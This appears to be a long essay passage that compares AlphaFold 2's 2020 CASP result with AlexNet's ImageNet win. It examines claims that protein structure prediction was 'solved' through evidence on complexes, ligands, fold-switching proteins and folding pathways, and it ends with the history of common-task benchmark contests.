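Ruder also asked what an ImageNet for language would look like. It would need millions of examples that represented the field's problems as a whole. The most popular collection of questions about passages of text had only a little over 100,000. Another had 570,000 pairs of sentences, and a program had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. But a program could classify about 67 per cent of the pairs correctly without reading the first sentence, by picking up on the habits of the people who wrote the second. Ruder favoured predicting the next word, because any text supplies examples without needing to be labelled. His ImageNet for language was therefore a training task that did not depend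 on anyone winning a contest.

On 30 November 2020, the day DeepMind announced its result, the AI news site Synced ran a headline calling AlphaFold *‘Biology’s ImageNet Moment’*. The phrase came from Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind research scientist who co-authored Jumper and colleagues' paper on the contest, so this version of the comparison came from someone involved in the project. Synced explained it as a reference to the image dataset that had helped to produce two successful networks, AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet in 2015.

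"ImageNet" can mean the collection of labelled pictures or AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest, so the comparison has two readings. In the first, ImageNet's counterpart is the Protein Data Bank, which researchers eventually used to build AlphaFold 2. In the second, AlphaFold 2 is the counterpart of AlexNet. Someone hoping to repeat the success would pay for data on the first reading, and for a team or a contest on the second.

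### The Protein Data Bank as ImageNet

Protein structure prediction had no standard dataset like ImageNet, so AlQuraishi (2019) introduced one, *ProteinNet*, more than a year before the 2020 contest. He credited such datasets with much of deep learning's success. They let researchers compare methods fairly and test new ideas whenever they liked. Programs could also use the data straight away, so people from outside the field could join in.

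The PDB had plenty of structures, but they needed a lot of preparation. Some had missing residues or broken fragments, and none came with an alignment of related sequences, which takes a great deal of computing to make. There was also no standard way to split the structures into training and test sets. A random split works reasonably well for photographs, because one picture usually reveals little about another. But proteins are related by evolution, so a random split would put close relatives in both sets, and a program could score well on a test protein by copying the structure of its relative in the training set.

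CASP avoids this problem, but it runs only every two years. It also lacks a validation set, which is a set of extra examples that researchers use to adjust a method before the final test. CAMEO, the automated blind benchmark, runs continuously, but it allows a fair comparison only between methods that take part at the same time. Its proteins also tend to have folds that are already known.

AlQuraishi's solution, ProteinNet, recreated six past CASP rounds, from 2006 to 2016. Each edition used that round's targets as test proteins and limited the training data to structures and sequences that were public when the round began. Someone with a new method could train it on the 2012 edition and see how it would have done against that year's entrants. They could also run it on several editions to separate improvements due to the method from those due to extra data. Between the earliest and latest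 editions, the number of structures grew from 34,557 to 104,059 and the number of sequences from 4.8 million to 332 million.

AlQuraishi took the most care with the validation sets, for which he held back seven groups of 32 proteins each, graded by how closely they resembled the training proteins. In the hardest group, fewer than 10 per cent of the residues matched those of the training proteins. Relatives that distant are difficult to detect by comparing two sequences, so he compared whole alignments.

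ProteinNet does not seem to have played any part in AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's team took its structures directly from the PDB and built its own sequence database. ProteinNet also had limits. *Mimetic Neural Networks*, a later study that did use it, ran its experiments without the pairwise statistics needed for coevolution, which it describes as impossible to download freely and computationally demanding to produce. In *PSP* (2022), researchers still complained that the lack of a training dataset and a benchmark was holding the field back. They released 1.3 million sequences, each with either an experimental structure or one predicted by another network.

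AlphaFold 2 arrived before protein researchers had a convenient public dataset on the scale of ImageNet. DeepMind had the staff and computers to prepare the data itself, and a convenient dataset probably matters more to groups that don't. But the network could not have learned without the protein structures themselves.

The PDB also does badly on Ruder's first condition, because it had only about 170,000 structures in 2020 and many were repeats. It does better on the second, since *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* calls it fortunate that these structures covered the range of folds well enough to train the program. But most of the structures came from crystals, and the review suggests that AlphaFold 2 is best understood as predicting the shape a protein takes under conditions where it is likely to crystallise.

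Ruder's idea fits the sequence databases best. Like ordinary text, protein sequences are available in enormous numbers without labels, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly by hiding residues in the alignments and having it fill them in. In this respect, AlphaFold 2 is closer to the language models of 2018 than to AlexNet.

### AlQuraishi's objection

AlQuraishi had wanted an ImageNet for proteins, but he rejected the comparison when people applied it to the 2020 result. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he defined the ImageNet moment as the first time deep learning beat conventional methods at image recognition and "made the field of computer vision take notice". He wrote that the nearest equivalent in protein structure prediction was the 2016 paper from Jinbo Xu's group, which used an image-recognition network to predict contacts. He considered AlphaFold 2 more like "having the ImageNet accuracies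 of 2020 in 2012".

AlQuraishi thought the comparison dated deep learning's arrival in protein science too late, because it had already succeeded on proteins by 2020. He also thought the comparison understated AlphaFold 2, since he considered the 2012 ImageNet advance incremental beside it.

Good evidence supports the first criticism. AlphaFold 2's main rivals in 2020 also used deep learning, whereas AlexNet's main rivals in 2012 still relied on hand-designed visual features, such as summaries of the edges in each part of a picture. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021) found that all of the top ten methods used deep learning to build models or to choose between them, and that the best method without it came 13th.

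Xu's improvement was also closer in size to AlexNet's. On the 2014 targets, his group's network got 45 per cent of its predicted contacts wrong, against 65 per cent for that year's winner. This cut the error rate by 31 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for AlexNet. Xu's test was not blind, however.

The 2018 contest is another candidate for biology's ImageNet moment. The best contact predictor's error rate fell from 53 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent in 2018, a relative reduction of 43 per cent, and this time the test was blind. Several groups had strong deep learning systems by then. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, which AlQuraishi co-wrote, calls that round "a watershed moment". Both 2016 and 2018 fit AlQuraishi's definition better than 2020, though it is hard to choose between them.

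The best reply is that a field changes course when people notice a result, which may be well after the method first works. AlexNet was not the first neural network to do well with images. Banks had used neural networks to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s, and in 2011 a network from a Swiss laboratory outperformed people at recognising traffic signs. People date the change to 2012 because most computer vision researchers took notice then. Being noticed by the field is also part of AlQuraishi's own definition, so being first is not enough to make Xu's paper the ImageNet moment.

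Whether the reply succeeds depends on who had to notice that deep learning worked. Structure predictors knew it well before AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2020. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of that year's meeting, reports that David Baker's and Yang Zhang's groups, two of the strongest in the field, each used a method that borrowed many ideas from AlphaFold 1.

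Most other biologists had less reason to care about these methods until the predictions were accurate enough to use. For them, even 2020 may be slightly too early a date. DeepMind (2025) calls the 2021 launch of its free database of predictions the "tipping point" for adoption, and counts more than 3 million users since. Both the account and the figure come from the company, but it makes sense that people would start using the predictions when they could look them up.

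AlQuraishi was objecting to the claim that AlphaFold was proteins' ImageNet moment, while Vinyals had called it biology's. The reply is fairly convincing for biology as a whole, but much less so for protein structure prediction.

### Comparing the size of the gains

AlQuraishi's second criticism can be checked with some arithmetic. AlexNet's top-5 error in 2012 was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. The reduction was:

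(26.2 − 15.3) / 26.2 = 0.416

AlexNet made about 42 per cent fewer errors than the runner-up. Ruder gives the figure as 41 per cent. AlexNet's error rate was also 46 per cent lower than that of the 2010 winner, which was 28.2 per cent. This second comparison is useful because CASP rounds are also two years apart.

For proteins, the simplest equivalent of an error rate is 100 minus the GDT_TS score. In MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), John Jumper put AlphaFold 2's lead over the next team on the hardest proteins at 25 points. Its median on those proteins was 87, so the runner-up scored about 62. The errors are then 13 and 38:

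(38 − 13) / 38 = 0.66

*Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) compared AlphaFold 2 with the best first-choice model from any other group on each of 38 difficult targets. This is a stricter comparison than one with the runner-up or any other single group. AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6, against 66.5 for the best of the other groups' models. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold 1's median score in 2018 was 68.5 on all targets and 58.9 on the hardest.

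| Comparison | Error being compared against | Winner's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and the 2012 runner-up | 26.2 | 15.3 | 42 per cent |
| AlexNet and the 2010 winner | 28.2 | 15.3 | 46 per cent |
| AlphaFold 1 and the 2018 runner-up, hardest targets | About 47 | 41.1 | About 13 per cent |
| AlphaFold 2 and the 2020 runner-up, hardest targets | About 38 | 13.0 | About 66 per cent |
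| AlphaFold 2 and the best of all other groups, difficult targets | 33.5 | 15.4 | 54 per cent |
| AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 1, hardest targets | 41.1 | 13.0 | 68 per cent |
| AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 1, all targets | 31.5 | 7.6 | 76 per cent |

The figure for the 2018 runner-up comes from Jumper's estimate that AlphaFold 1 led by around six points.

The review *Protein Structure Prediction* compares AlphaFold 2 with the runner-up, the Baker group, across all targets, which these GDT_TS figures do not. It uses TM-score, a different measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 over 87 targets and the Baker group 0.74. AlphaFold 2's shortfall from a perfect score was therefore 65 per cent smaller, almost the same reduction as for the hardest targets on GDT_TS.

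AlphaFold 2's gain was larger than AlexNet's in all these comparisons, but it may not have been as large as AlQuraishi's analogy implies. The image contest's last winner, in 2017, had an error rate of 2.25 per cent. A program that accurate in 2012 would have made 91 per cent fewer errors than the runner-up, whereas the largest reduction in the table for AlphaFold 2 is 76 per cent.

However, 100 may be the wrong starting point, because experimental structures contain errors and even a perfect method would fall short of it. The answer depends heavily on the highest realistic score, which nobody knows exactly. If it is 95, the level above which *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* counts a prediction as within experimental accuracy, the error on all targets falls from 26.5 for AlphaFold 1 to 2.6 for AlphaFold 2. That is a reduction of 90 per cent, and the analogy looks about right. But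 Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that earlier rounds had suggested a limit of about 90. AlphaFold 2's median is above that, so its error would be negative.

The two scales also differ in that image labels are scored as right or wrong, while GDT_TS gives partial credit for each residue. A model with every residue 1.5 Å out of place would score 75, an "error" of 25, even though the whole fold was correct. The image figure is also an average over all the pictures, including the worst failures, while most of the protein figures are medians, which the worst failures barely affect. Jumper and colleagues give AlphaFold 2's mean as 88.0 for its first-choice models, so using the mean would raise its error on all targets from 7.6 to 12.0. The image contest also drew its test pictures from similar sources each year, while every CASP round has new proteins, and those in 2020 were unusually hard.

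Later progress is perhaps better evidence for AlQuraishi's view. In the five years after AlexNet, the winning error in the image contest fell by another 85 per cent. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, left little room for improvement on single-protein prediction, the task it was built for. Accuracy on that task improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all by 2024, according to CASP's overview of the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

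### Data, people and reuse

The comparison also involves the data behind each system, the people who made it and what others could do with it. The table lists these alongside the two features already discussed.

| Feature | AlexNet, 2012 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain over rivals | 42 per cent fewer errors | Roughly 54 to 66 per cent less error | Larger for AlphaFold 2 |
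| Earlier success of deep learning | Main rivals used hand-designed features | All of the top ten methods used deep learning | Different |
| Origin and cost of the data | Pictures from the web, labelled with a few clicks each | Laboratory experiments, on the order of $100,000 per structure | Very different |
| Knowledge of the subject built in | Little beyond the importance of neighbouring pixels | A good deal about evolution, geometry and chemistry | Different in degree |
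| Who made it | Three researchers at a university | A large team at a company | Different |
| Release of code | About two months after the contest | Over seven months after the contest | Slower for AlphaFold 2 |
| Reuse of the method | Starting point for many kinds of image task | Mostly problems involving proteins and other biological molecules | Narrower for AlphaFold 2 |

The two cases differ most in their data. Fei-Fei Li's team could decide to build ImageNet and pay crowd workers to label it, but nobody could have commissioned the PDB that way. At Hill and Stein's estimate of $100,000 per structure, 170,000 structures would cost about $17 billion. This figure is rough because repeat structures of the same protein are often cheaper and some difficult proteins cost far more. Laboratories built up the collection over about 50 years because they wanted to understand particular proteins,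 and machine learning researchers got it for free.

The small number of structures also affected the design of the network. According to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, DeepMind wanted to make the most of inductive bias, the assumptions that designers build into a network so that it does not have to learn them from examples. AlexNet, a convolutional network, had a simple built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and it could learn most of the rest from 1.2 million labelled pictures. AlphaFold 2 had far fewer examples, so its designers built in much more, including the triangle updates and the treatment of each residue's backbone as a rigid piece.

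AlQuraishi argues that structure prediction had become almost entirely a machine learning problem by the late 2010s, and that the AlphaFold 2 team needed only some expertise in proteins. The system's design drew on biology, but this is compatible with his view, since much of that biology had been in the literature for decades. The difficulty was in building a network that could make good use of it.

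AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 are similar in that both replaced stages of the work that people had previously designed by hand. AlexNet learned visual features directly from the pixels, while earlier programs had used features designed by people. AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the aligned sequences and needed no separate step to build the structure.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton made AlexNet at the University of Toronto, using two graphics cards intended for video games. AlphaFold 2 had 18 joint first authors, by AlQuraishi's count. He gives most of the credit to the individuals on the team, but thinks DeepMind's way of organising them also mattered. They were experienced professionals with few administrative duties, all working towards the same goal. University laboratories depend on students and junior researchers who soon move on and need to build a reputation for their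 own work.

AlQuraishi also saw a disadvantage in this. If many laboratories had solved the problem over ten years, instead of one company in four, they would have published more ideas along the way, and some might have been useful elsewhere. He still preferred to have AlphaFold 2. The situation was different in 2012, when a small university group could afford the equipment to repeat the winning experiment.

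DeepMind was also slower than the Toronto team to let other people use its work. The Toronto team released the code for running its network on graphics cards with its paper in December 2012, about two months after the contest. AlQuraishi found DeepMind's talk at the 2020 conference "almost entirely devoid of detail", and DeepMind didn't publish its full method and code until July 2021. The talk particularly disappointed him because DeepMind had shared enough in its 2018 talks for other groups to reproduce many of its results straight away. Still, the delay was shorter than some had feared. The Oxford account had warned that the paper might take more than a year.

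The biggest difference between AlphaFold 2 and an ImageNet moment in Ruder's sense is reuse. Researchers soon found that a network trained on ImageNet had learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for almost any task involving pictures. They adapted such networks to find objects in a scene, trace their outlines, work out people's poses and recognise actions in videos. A 2014 study that Ruder cites found that adapting a network worked well with as little as one example per category. Ruder reports that by 2018, computer vision researchers considered it foolhardy not to start from a network trained on ImageNet.

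AlphaFold 2 is harder to apply to other subjects, because its main source of information is a set of related sequences. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* raises doubts about whether the approach would work even for RNA, another chain molecule found in cells, because the method needs enough known structures. AlQuraishi expected DeepMind to move on to complexes of several proteins, although he thought there was only about a tenth as much data for them. He foresaw more trouble after that, because companies own much of the data on how proteins bind to drug-like molecules, and biologists have not agreed on a precise definition of a protein's function or on how to score predictions of it. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the approach to complexes with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but these are still problems of molecular structure.

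DeepMind has released more than 200 million of AlphaFold 2's predictions. Biologists mostly reuse these, and many never run the network themselves. Some comparisons that structural biologists made at the time fit this use better than ImageNet does. Pereira and colleagues likened AlphaFold 2 to the sequence search programs of the 1990s, which let any biochemist look for relatives of a protein. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* compares it to a new experimental technique for determining structures. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi suggested that it might do for the study of protein structure what DNA sequencing had done for genomics, by supplying large amounts of a kind of data that had always been scarce.

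## What it meant to call protein folding solved

DeepMind titled its announcement of 30 November 2020 "AlphaFold: a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". It described the challenge as working out what shapes proteins fold into, and said CASP's organisers had recognised AlphaFold as a solution. The announcement also listed what DeepMind still had to learn, including how several proteins form a complex, how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and exactly where every side chain sits.

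"In some sense the problem is solved," John Moult told *Nature* the same day, in a report that Scientific American reprinted as *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. According to the article, AlphaFold had trouble with NMR structures and with proteins whose neighbours in a complex distort their shape.

In CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), Andriy Kryshtafovych called the problem "largely solved for single proteins", and a note to editors described protein complexes as "a next frontier". MIT Technology Review left these limits out of its headline, announcing that DeepMind's AI "has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology".

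By an older standard, the organisers could have called protein folding solved two years earlier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that in 2018 the trend line for the best models was already above 60 for even the hardest proteins, which usually means that the fold is right. They call this a solution to the problem "as classically defined, for most targets". The advance in 2020 was accuracy comparable to an experiment's. In 2021 they concluded that the problem of computing structures to atomic accuracy was solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". The word "ordered" excludes proteins that have no fixed shape, and many proteins have stretches like this.

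### Several problems under one name

AlQuraishi defended the word "solution", although part of him wished that nobody had used it. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he listed five problems that people call protein folding:

- predicting the structure of a single domain
- predicting a whole chain, which may contain several domains
- predicting a complex of several chains
- predicting the main shapes of a protein that has more than one
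- predicting the route by which a chain folds

Each of these problems is harder if the program has only the protein's own sequence and no related ones. AlQuraishi judged that AlphaFold 2 had solved a version of the second problem. Given related sequences, it could predict more than 90 per cent of ordinary single chains to within 3 or 4 Å. He counted a chain as ordinary if it does not need a metal, another molecule or a partner protein to hold its shape.

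His case for calling this a solution depends on a distinction between science and engineering. Engineering problems can be extremely hard and expensive, but specialists know what pieces they need. In a scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach a solution, and finding out may take a year or a century. Structure prediction was a scientific problem before AlphaFold 2, which is why his own forecast had been wrong. Once people knew that a solution was possible, he argued, most of the remaining work was engineering. He made an exception for the question of how a protein reaches its folded shape, and possibly for proteins with several shapes. He accepted that some of the leftover cases might take more work than the original problem, but thought that anyone who insisted on settling all of them first would never get to use the word "solved".

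One weakness of this argument is that it relies on a forecast. If complexes were only an engineering problem in 2020, existing ideas and enough effort should have produced accurate predictions of them fairly soon. AlQuraishi expected this. He predicted that moving from single chains to complexes would be easier than solving single chains had been, and he wouldn't bet on the shortage of known complexes being a serious obstacle.

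### Disputes over accuracy

Most published objections accept that AlphaFold 2 predicts single chains well, but four structural biologists disputed this in a February 2022 letter to *Science*, writing that the protein-folding problem was "not yet solved". Helliwell, in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, quotes their argument that even the best predicted backbones were only about as accurate as experimental structures at 4 Å resolution. Resolution is roughly the finest detail the data can show, so smaller numbers are better. At 4 Å, a crystallographer can usually follow the chain but struggles to place the side chains.

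Helliwell, a crystallographer at the University of Manchester, checked this on an enzyme from sheep liver that he had studied for his doctorate in the 1970s. He took AlphaFold's prediction for the human version of the enzyme, fitted it into X-ray data with a resolution of 2 Å, and let software adjust it to match. Crystallographers measure the match with the R factor:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

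Here F_obs is the strength of each scattered wave in the experiment and F_calc is the strength that the model would produce. A lower value means a better fit, and Helliwell's result of 21 per cent is typical for a structure at that resolution. The map also showed a sulphate ion and water molecules that were not in the prediction. Helliwell estimated that such a prediction would have saved him about a year of his doctorate.

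The test shows only that the prediction was a good starting point, not that it was accurate to 2 Å by itself, because the software had already corrected the model using the experimental data. It was probably also an easy case, because researchers had published the sheep enzyme's structure in 1995 and DeepMind trained the network on the PDB. Randy Read's group ran a broader check, trying predictions from the 2020 contest as starting models for solving crystal structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that only two of the proteins tested lacked a good enough model.

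*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* argues that accuracy on single chains has levelled off because most predictions are now as close to the experimental structures as the errors in those structures allow. The share of bad scores is still falling, though. Of the 54 proteins and parts of proteins that the assessors scored in 2024, 33 had at least one model with a score of 90 or more. Size seems to be the main remaining difficulty, since 18 of the other 21 came from proteins of at least 500 residues.

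AlphaFold 3 had the same median score as AlphaFold 2 on these targets but a higher average, because it failed less often. It led by more than 10 points on seven targets. The predictions were also good enough to help check the experiments, and one assessor used them to suggest possible corrections to three structures from electron microscopy.

### Predicting from a single sequence

A protein folds without information about related proteins, so some critics wanted a solution that did not use related sequences either. AlphaFold 2 tends to be less accurate when few related sequences are available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that very few of its predictions are really bad even then, and that the method therefore works on single sequences if getting the fold right is enough.

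But a correct prediction from a single sequence does not prove that the network inferred the structure from that sequence, because its training data may have included a similar protein. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, describe cases where AlphaFold 2 produced a protein's less common shape from a single sequence in one pass, and they take this as a sign of memorisation.

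AlQuraishi had worked on the single-sequence problem for over a decade, and he compared solving it now to finding a second proof of a theorem, which would be interesting in itself but matter less to outsiders. The objection makes little practical difference for a natural protein with plenty of known relatives. It matters more for proteins designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary relatives. Some newer programs, such as Apple's SimpleFold, do without alignments, but the 2024 contest had too few proteins with small alignments to show how much the problem persists.

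### Complexes of several proteins

AlphaFold 2 predicted only single chains in 2020. Thirty-nine groups entered the contest's separate category for complexes, where results had improved little since 2018. Most groups modelled each chain separately and then tried to fit the models together, which goes wrong if the chains change shape when they bind.

Accuracy rose enormously in the 2022 round, once groups applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes. In 2024 the contest included 40 of them. The assessors measured how well each model reproduced the contacts between chains, using a score called F1:

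F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of predicted contacts that are real, and R is the share of real contacts that the model predicts. If both are 80 per cent, the score is 0.8, which is about the average for the best models. The organisers do not know the highest realistic score, but they think it is probably higher. Scores were somewhat better than in 2022, perhaps partly because the targets were easier. AlphaFold 3 was only a little better than AlphaFold 2.

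Predicting how an antibody binds the molecule it recognises remains difficult. The two have not evolved together over long periods, so their sequences lack the paired mutations that would show where they touch. Even the best models were poor for three of the eight antibody targets. The most successful group combined many AlphaFold runs with an older program that uses physics to fit proteins together.

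AlQuraishi's forecast about complexes has therefore held up fairly well. The big advance came within two years and used methods that already existed. Progress then slowed before predictions of complexes became as accurate as those of single chains, and the organisers suspect that a shortage of training data is part of the reason.

### Small molecules and unfamiliar cases

AlphaFold 2 does not model drugs, metals or other small molecules, but it sometimes correctly predicts the parts of a protein that surround them. In the 2020 contest it accurately predicted the binding sites for zinc in two proteins and for two haem groups in another, although its calculations included neither zinc nor haem. AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs predict the structure of a protein together with the molecule bound to it.

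For the 2024 contest, the drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 structures of small molecules bound to four proteins. AlphaFold 3's median error in placing the molecule was just over 1 Å, lower than any participating group's. An error below 2.5 Å usually counts as a success, but the organisers doubt that this would satisfy a chemist deciding which compound to make next, and suggest a cutoff of 1 Å instead. About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met that cutoff, and some of the rest were far off.

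The companies also provided data on how strongly some of the molecules bind. Groups had to rank the molecules, and the assessors scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The organisers call the result of 0.42 very unsuccessful. Ignoring ties, it means about 71 per cent of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Groups did no better when given the experimental structures, so inaccurate structures were apparently not the main problem.

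Even the good results for placing molecules may not carry over to new drugs. The four proteins are well-known drug targets, and the PDB already contained structures of them with other molecules attached, as well as fragments resembling many of the test compounds. *Progress and Bottlenecks* cites a recent benchmark in which performance "degrades dramatically for novel complexes". The contest had only one target with a new class of compound. One group placed it accurately, which is encouraging, but a single case is weak evidence of how often that would happen. Lee and Porter also cite studies in which these programs failed to generalise to unfamiliar small molecules and peptides (short chains of amino acids). The evidence so far supports using the programs to refine known drugs more than to discover new ones.

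### Proteins with more than one shape

Many proteins change shape as they work. The most extreme cases are fold-switching proteins, in which part of the chain refolds into a different structure. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, changes from a bundle of helices into a sheet when the protein binds to its partners, which gives it a different job. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4 to 5 per cent of proteins switch folds.

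*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 fold-switching proteins. A method succeeded if it produced both known shapes of the part that switches.

| Method | Successes out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
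| SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AF-cluster | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

SPEACH_AF and AF-cluster are ways to get more varied predictions from AlphaFold 2. The first hides some columns of the alignment of related sequences, and the second divides those sequences into groups and runs the network on each group.

Both shapes of these proteins were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, so the test favoured the network. The researchers then tried seven fold-switching proteins whose second shape had become known only after training, and AlphaFold predicted that shape for just one. Seven is a small sample, but the result fits their view that many of the successes came from memorisation. The network's confidence scores did not reliably identify correct models either. About 30 per cent of AF-cluster's models matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70 per cent of its highest-ranked models.

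Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, dispute the memorisation explanation. They argue that different groups of related sequences contain evidence for different shapes, which AlphaFold 2 can use. In support, they found that AlphaFold 2 predicted the correct shapes less often when they shuffled the columns of the alignments.

Lee and Porter answer with an experiment on CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained without the proteins' alternative shapes. They gave CFold the 12 groups of sequences that Wayment-Steele's team had highlighted, and none of its 1,200 predictions matched an experimental structure. This is good evidence that training data matters for fold switching. But in Bryant and Noé's broader test, CFold predicted 57 per cent of alternative shapes correctly. Most of these involved smaller changes than fold switching, such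 as one domain turning relative to another, so the network can generalise to some movements it has not seen.

Porter is an author of both critical papers, but other recent work on AlphaFold 3 gives similar results. *AlphaInterp* (2026) examined 46 pairs of proteins that have similar sequences but fold differently in one region. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same structure for both members of a pair, with an average difference of 2.02 Å in those regions. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026), researchers mutated residues known to trigger fold switching in 15 proteins, and AlphaFold 3's predictions changed little.

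Other kinds of shape change were also difficult in the 2024 contest. The assessors counted five of the ten targets with several distinct shapes as partial successes, and only one of those five involved an accurate model of a previously unknown shape. AlQuraishi was right to be unsure whether this problem was just engineering.

Memorisation can still be useful. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* (2025) presents CF-random, a method that uses the structures AlphaFold 2 has learned, and reports that it predicts fold switching better than earlier methods. Such a method is most likely to work when a protein's second shape resembles a structure already in the PDB.

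### How proteins fold

The remaining objections are mainly about the word "folding". Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance* praises AlphaFold's predictions of a protein's dominant structure but points out that how the protein reaches that structure is still unsolved. Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, compare AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why". Like the letter to *Science*, they call for a theory that derives a protein's structure from physics and chemistry. In their view, AlphaFold has found patterns, as Kepler did in the movements of the planets, and biology still needs a Newton to explain them.

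Chen and colleagues disagree with CASP's organisers about which question to call the protein folding problem, but they do not deny that the predictions are accurate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues use "the classical protein folding problem" to mean computing a structure from a sequence, while Chen and colleagues say the classic problem is how physical chemistry selects that structure. Calling the first question structure prediction removes most of the conflict. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) do this in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, where they call structure prediction solved and the shapes of disordered proteins a new frontier.

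The organisers reject one version of the objection, that a true solution must include the folding route. This idea goes back to Levinthal's point that a protein has far too many shapes to try them all, which led some scientists to conclude that each protein must follow a specific path. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider this a fallacy. A protein's energy falls as it folds, and this guides it towards the final shape without a special path. Scientists have also designed many proteins that fold successfully, without designing a route for any of them. This is a good argument that a program can predict structures without knowing the route, but it does not show what the route is.

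AlphaFold 2 revises its predicted structure many times, and these intermediate structures might resemble the stages of real folding. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested this idea on 170 proteins. In laboratory experiments, 90 of these had folded in a single step and 80 had passed through intermediate stages. The researchers modified seven prediction programs to record their intermediate structures, then used these to guess which way each protein folded.

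The best guesses came from RoseTTAFold, a program from David Baker's laboratory, which scored about 0.68 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guessing from the length of the chain alone scored 0.74. DeepMind supplied one recording per protein for AlphaFold 2, too few for the same measure, but AlphaFold 2's accuracy of 61 per cent was similar to RoseTTAFold's. All the programs beat chance, so their intermediate structures contain some information about folding, but apparently not much.

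Researchers have since built programs to predict folding routes. *FoldPAthreader* (2024) uses AlphaFold's database of predicted structures, on the theory that the parts of a protein that evolution has preserved tend to form first. Its developers report that it captures at least some of the basic physics, but there is little data to test such programs on. In *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*, Wells, Newaz and colleagues (2026) searched the literature for experiments that had determined the three-dimensional structures of folding stages. They found six such experiments, each covering two to four stages of one protein. When they tried AlphaFold 2 on stages that form while the cell is still building the chain, it did not perform well. For another 30 proteins, the available data shows only which part of the final structure folds first. This is far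 too little data to train a network on folding routes the way DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on finished structures.

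## How a contest result became an accepted turning point

Many popular accounts treat AlphaFold 2's win in 2020 as the start of a new period in biology. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) opens with hundreds of scientists at their screens "to watch a new era of science unfold". An account like this, in which one result divides a field's history in two, is a milestone narrative. The accuracy of the predictions only partly explains why people tell the story this way. Cheap DNA sequencing and better electron microscopes also transformed biology, but few people could give a date for either change. AlphaFold 2's success had a clear date because it came in a contest, and over the next four years DeepMind's releases and a series of prizes gave people reasons to remember it.

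### The common task method

CASP works much like a method that DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted in the 1980s for speech recognition and machine translation. Liberman calls this method a "common task" in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*. Researchers share training data and compete openly, and an agreed numerical measure shows whose approach works best.

The sociologists Koch and Peterson explain in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) why DARPA wanted such a method. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared speech recognition to schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and the field struggled for years afterwards to get funding. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would run their programs on previously unseen recordings, the team whose program transcribed the most words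 correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a program from Carnegie Mellon University that followed hand-written rules, which surprised everyone involved. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled which approach was better.

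In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) argues that such contests took hold because outsiders distrusted the field and wanted proof of progress. CASP also began with distrust, but scientists set it up themselves, and the winner gets no grant.

A shared score also makes important results easier to identify. Koch and Peterson note that researchers read small gains as steady progress and a large jump as a sign of a major innovation. Campolo stresses that benchmarks usually produce small, regular improvements, as each leading program is soon overtaken by another. Such steady progress rarely gives historians a single date to mark, but it makes an unusually large jump easy to see.

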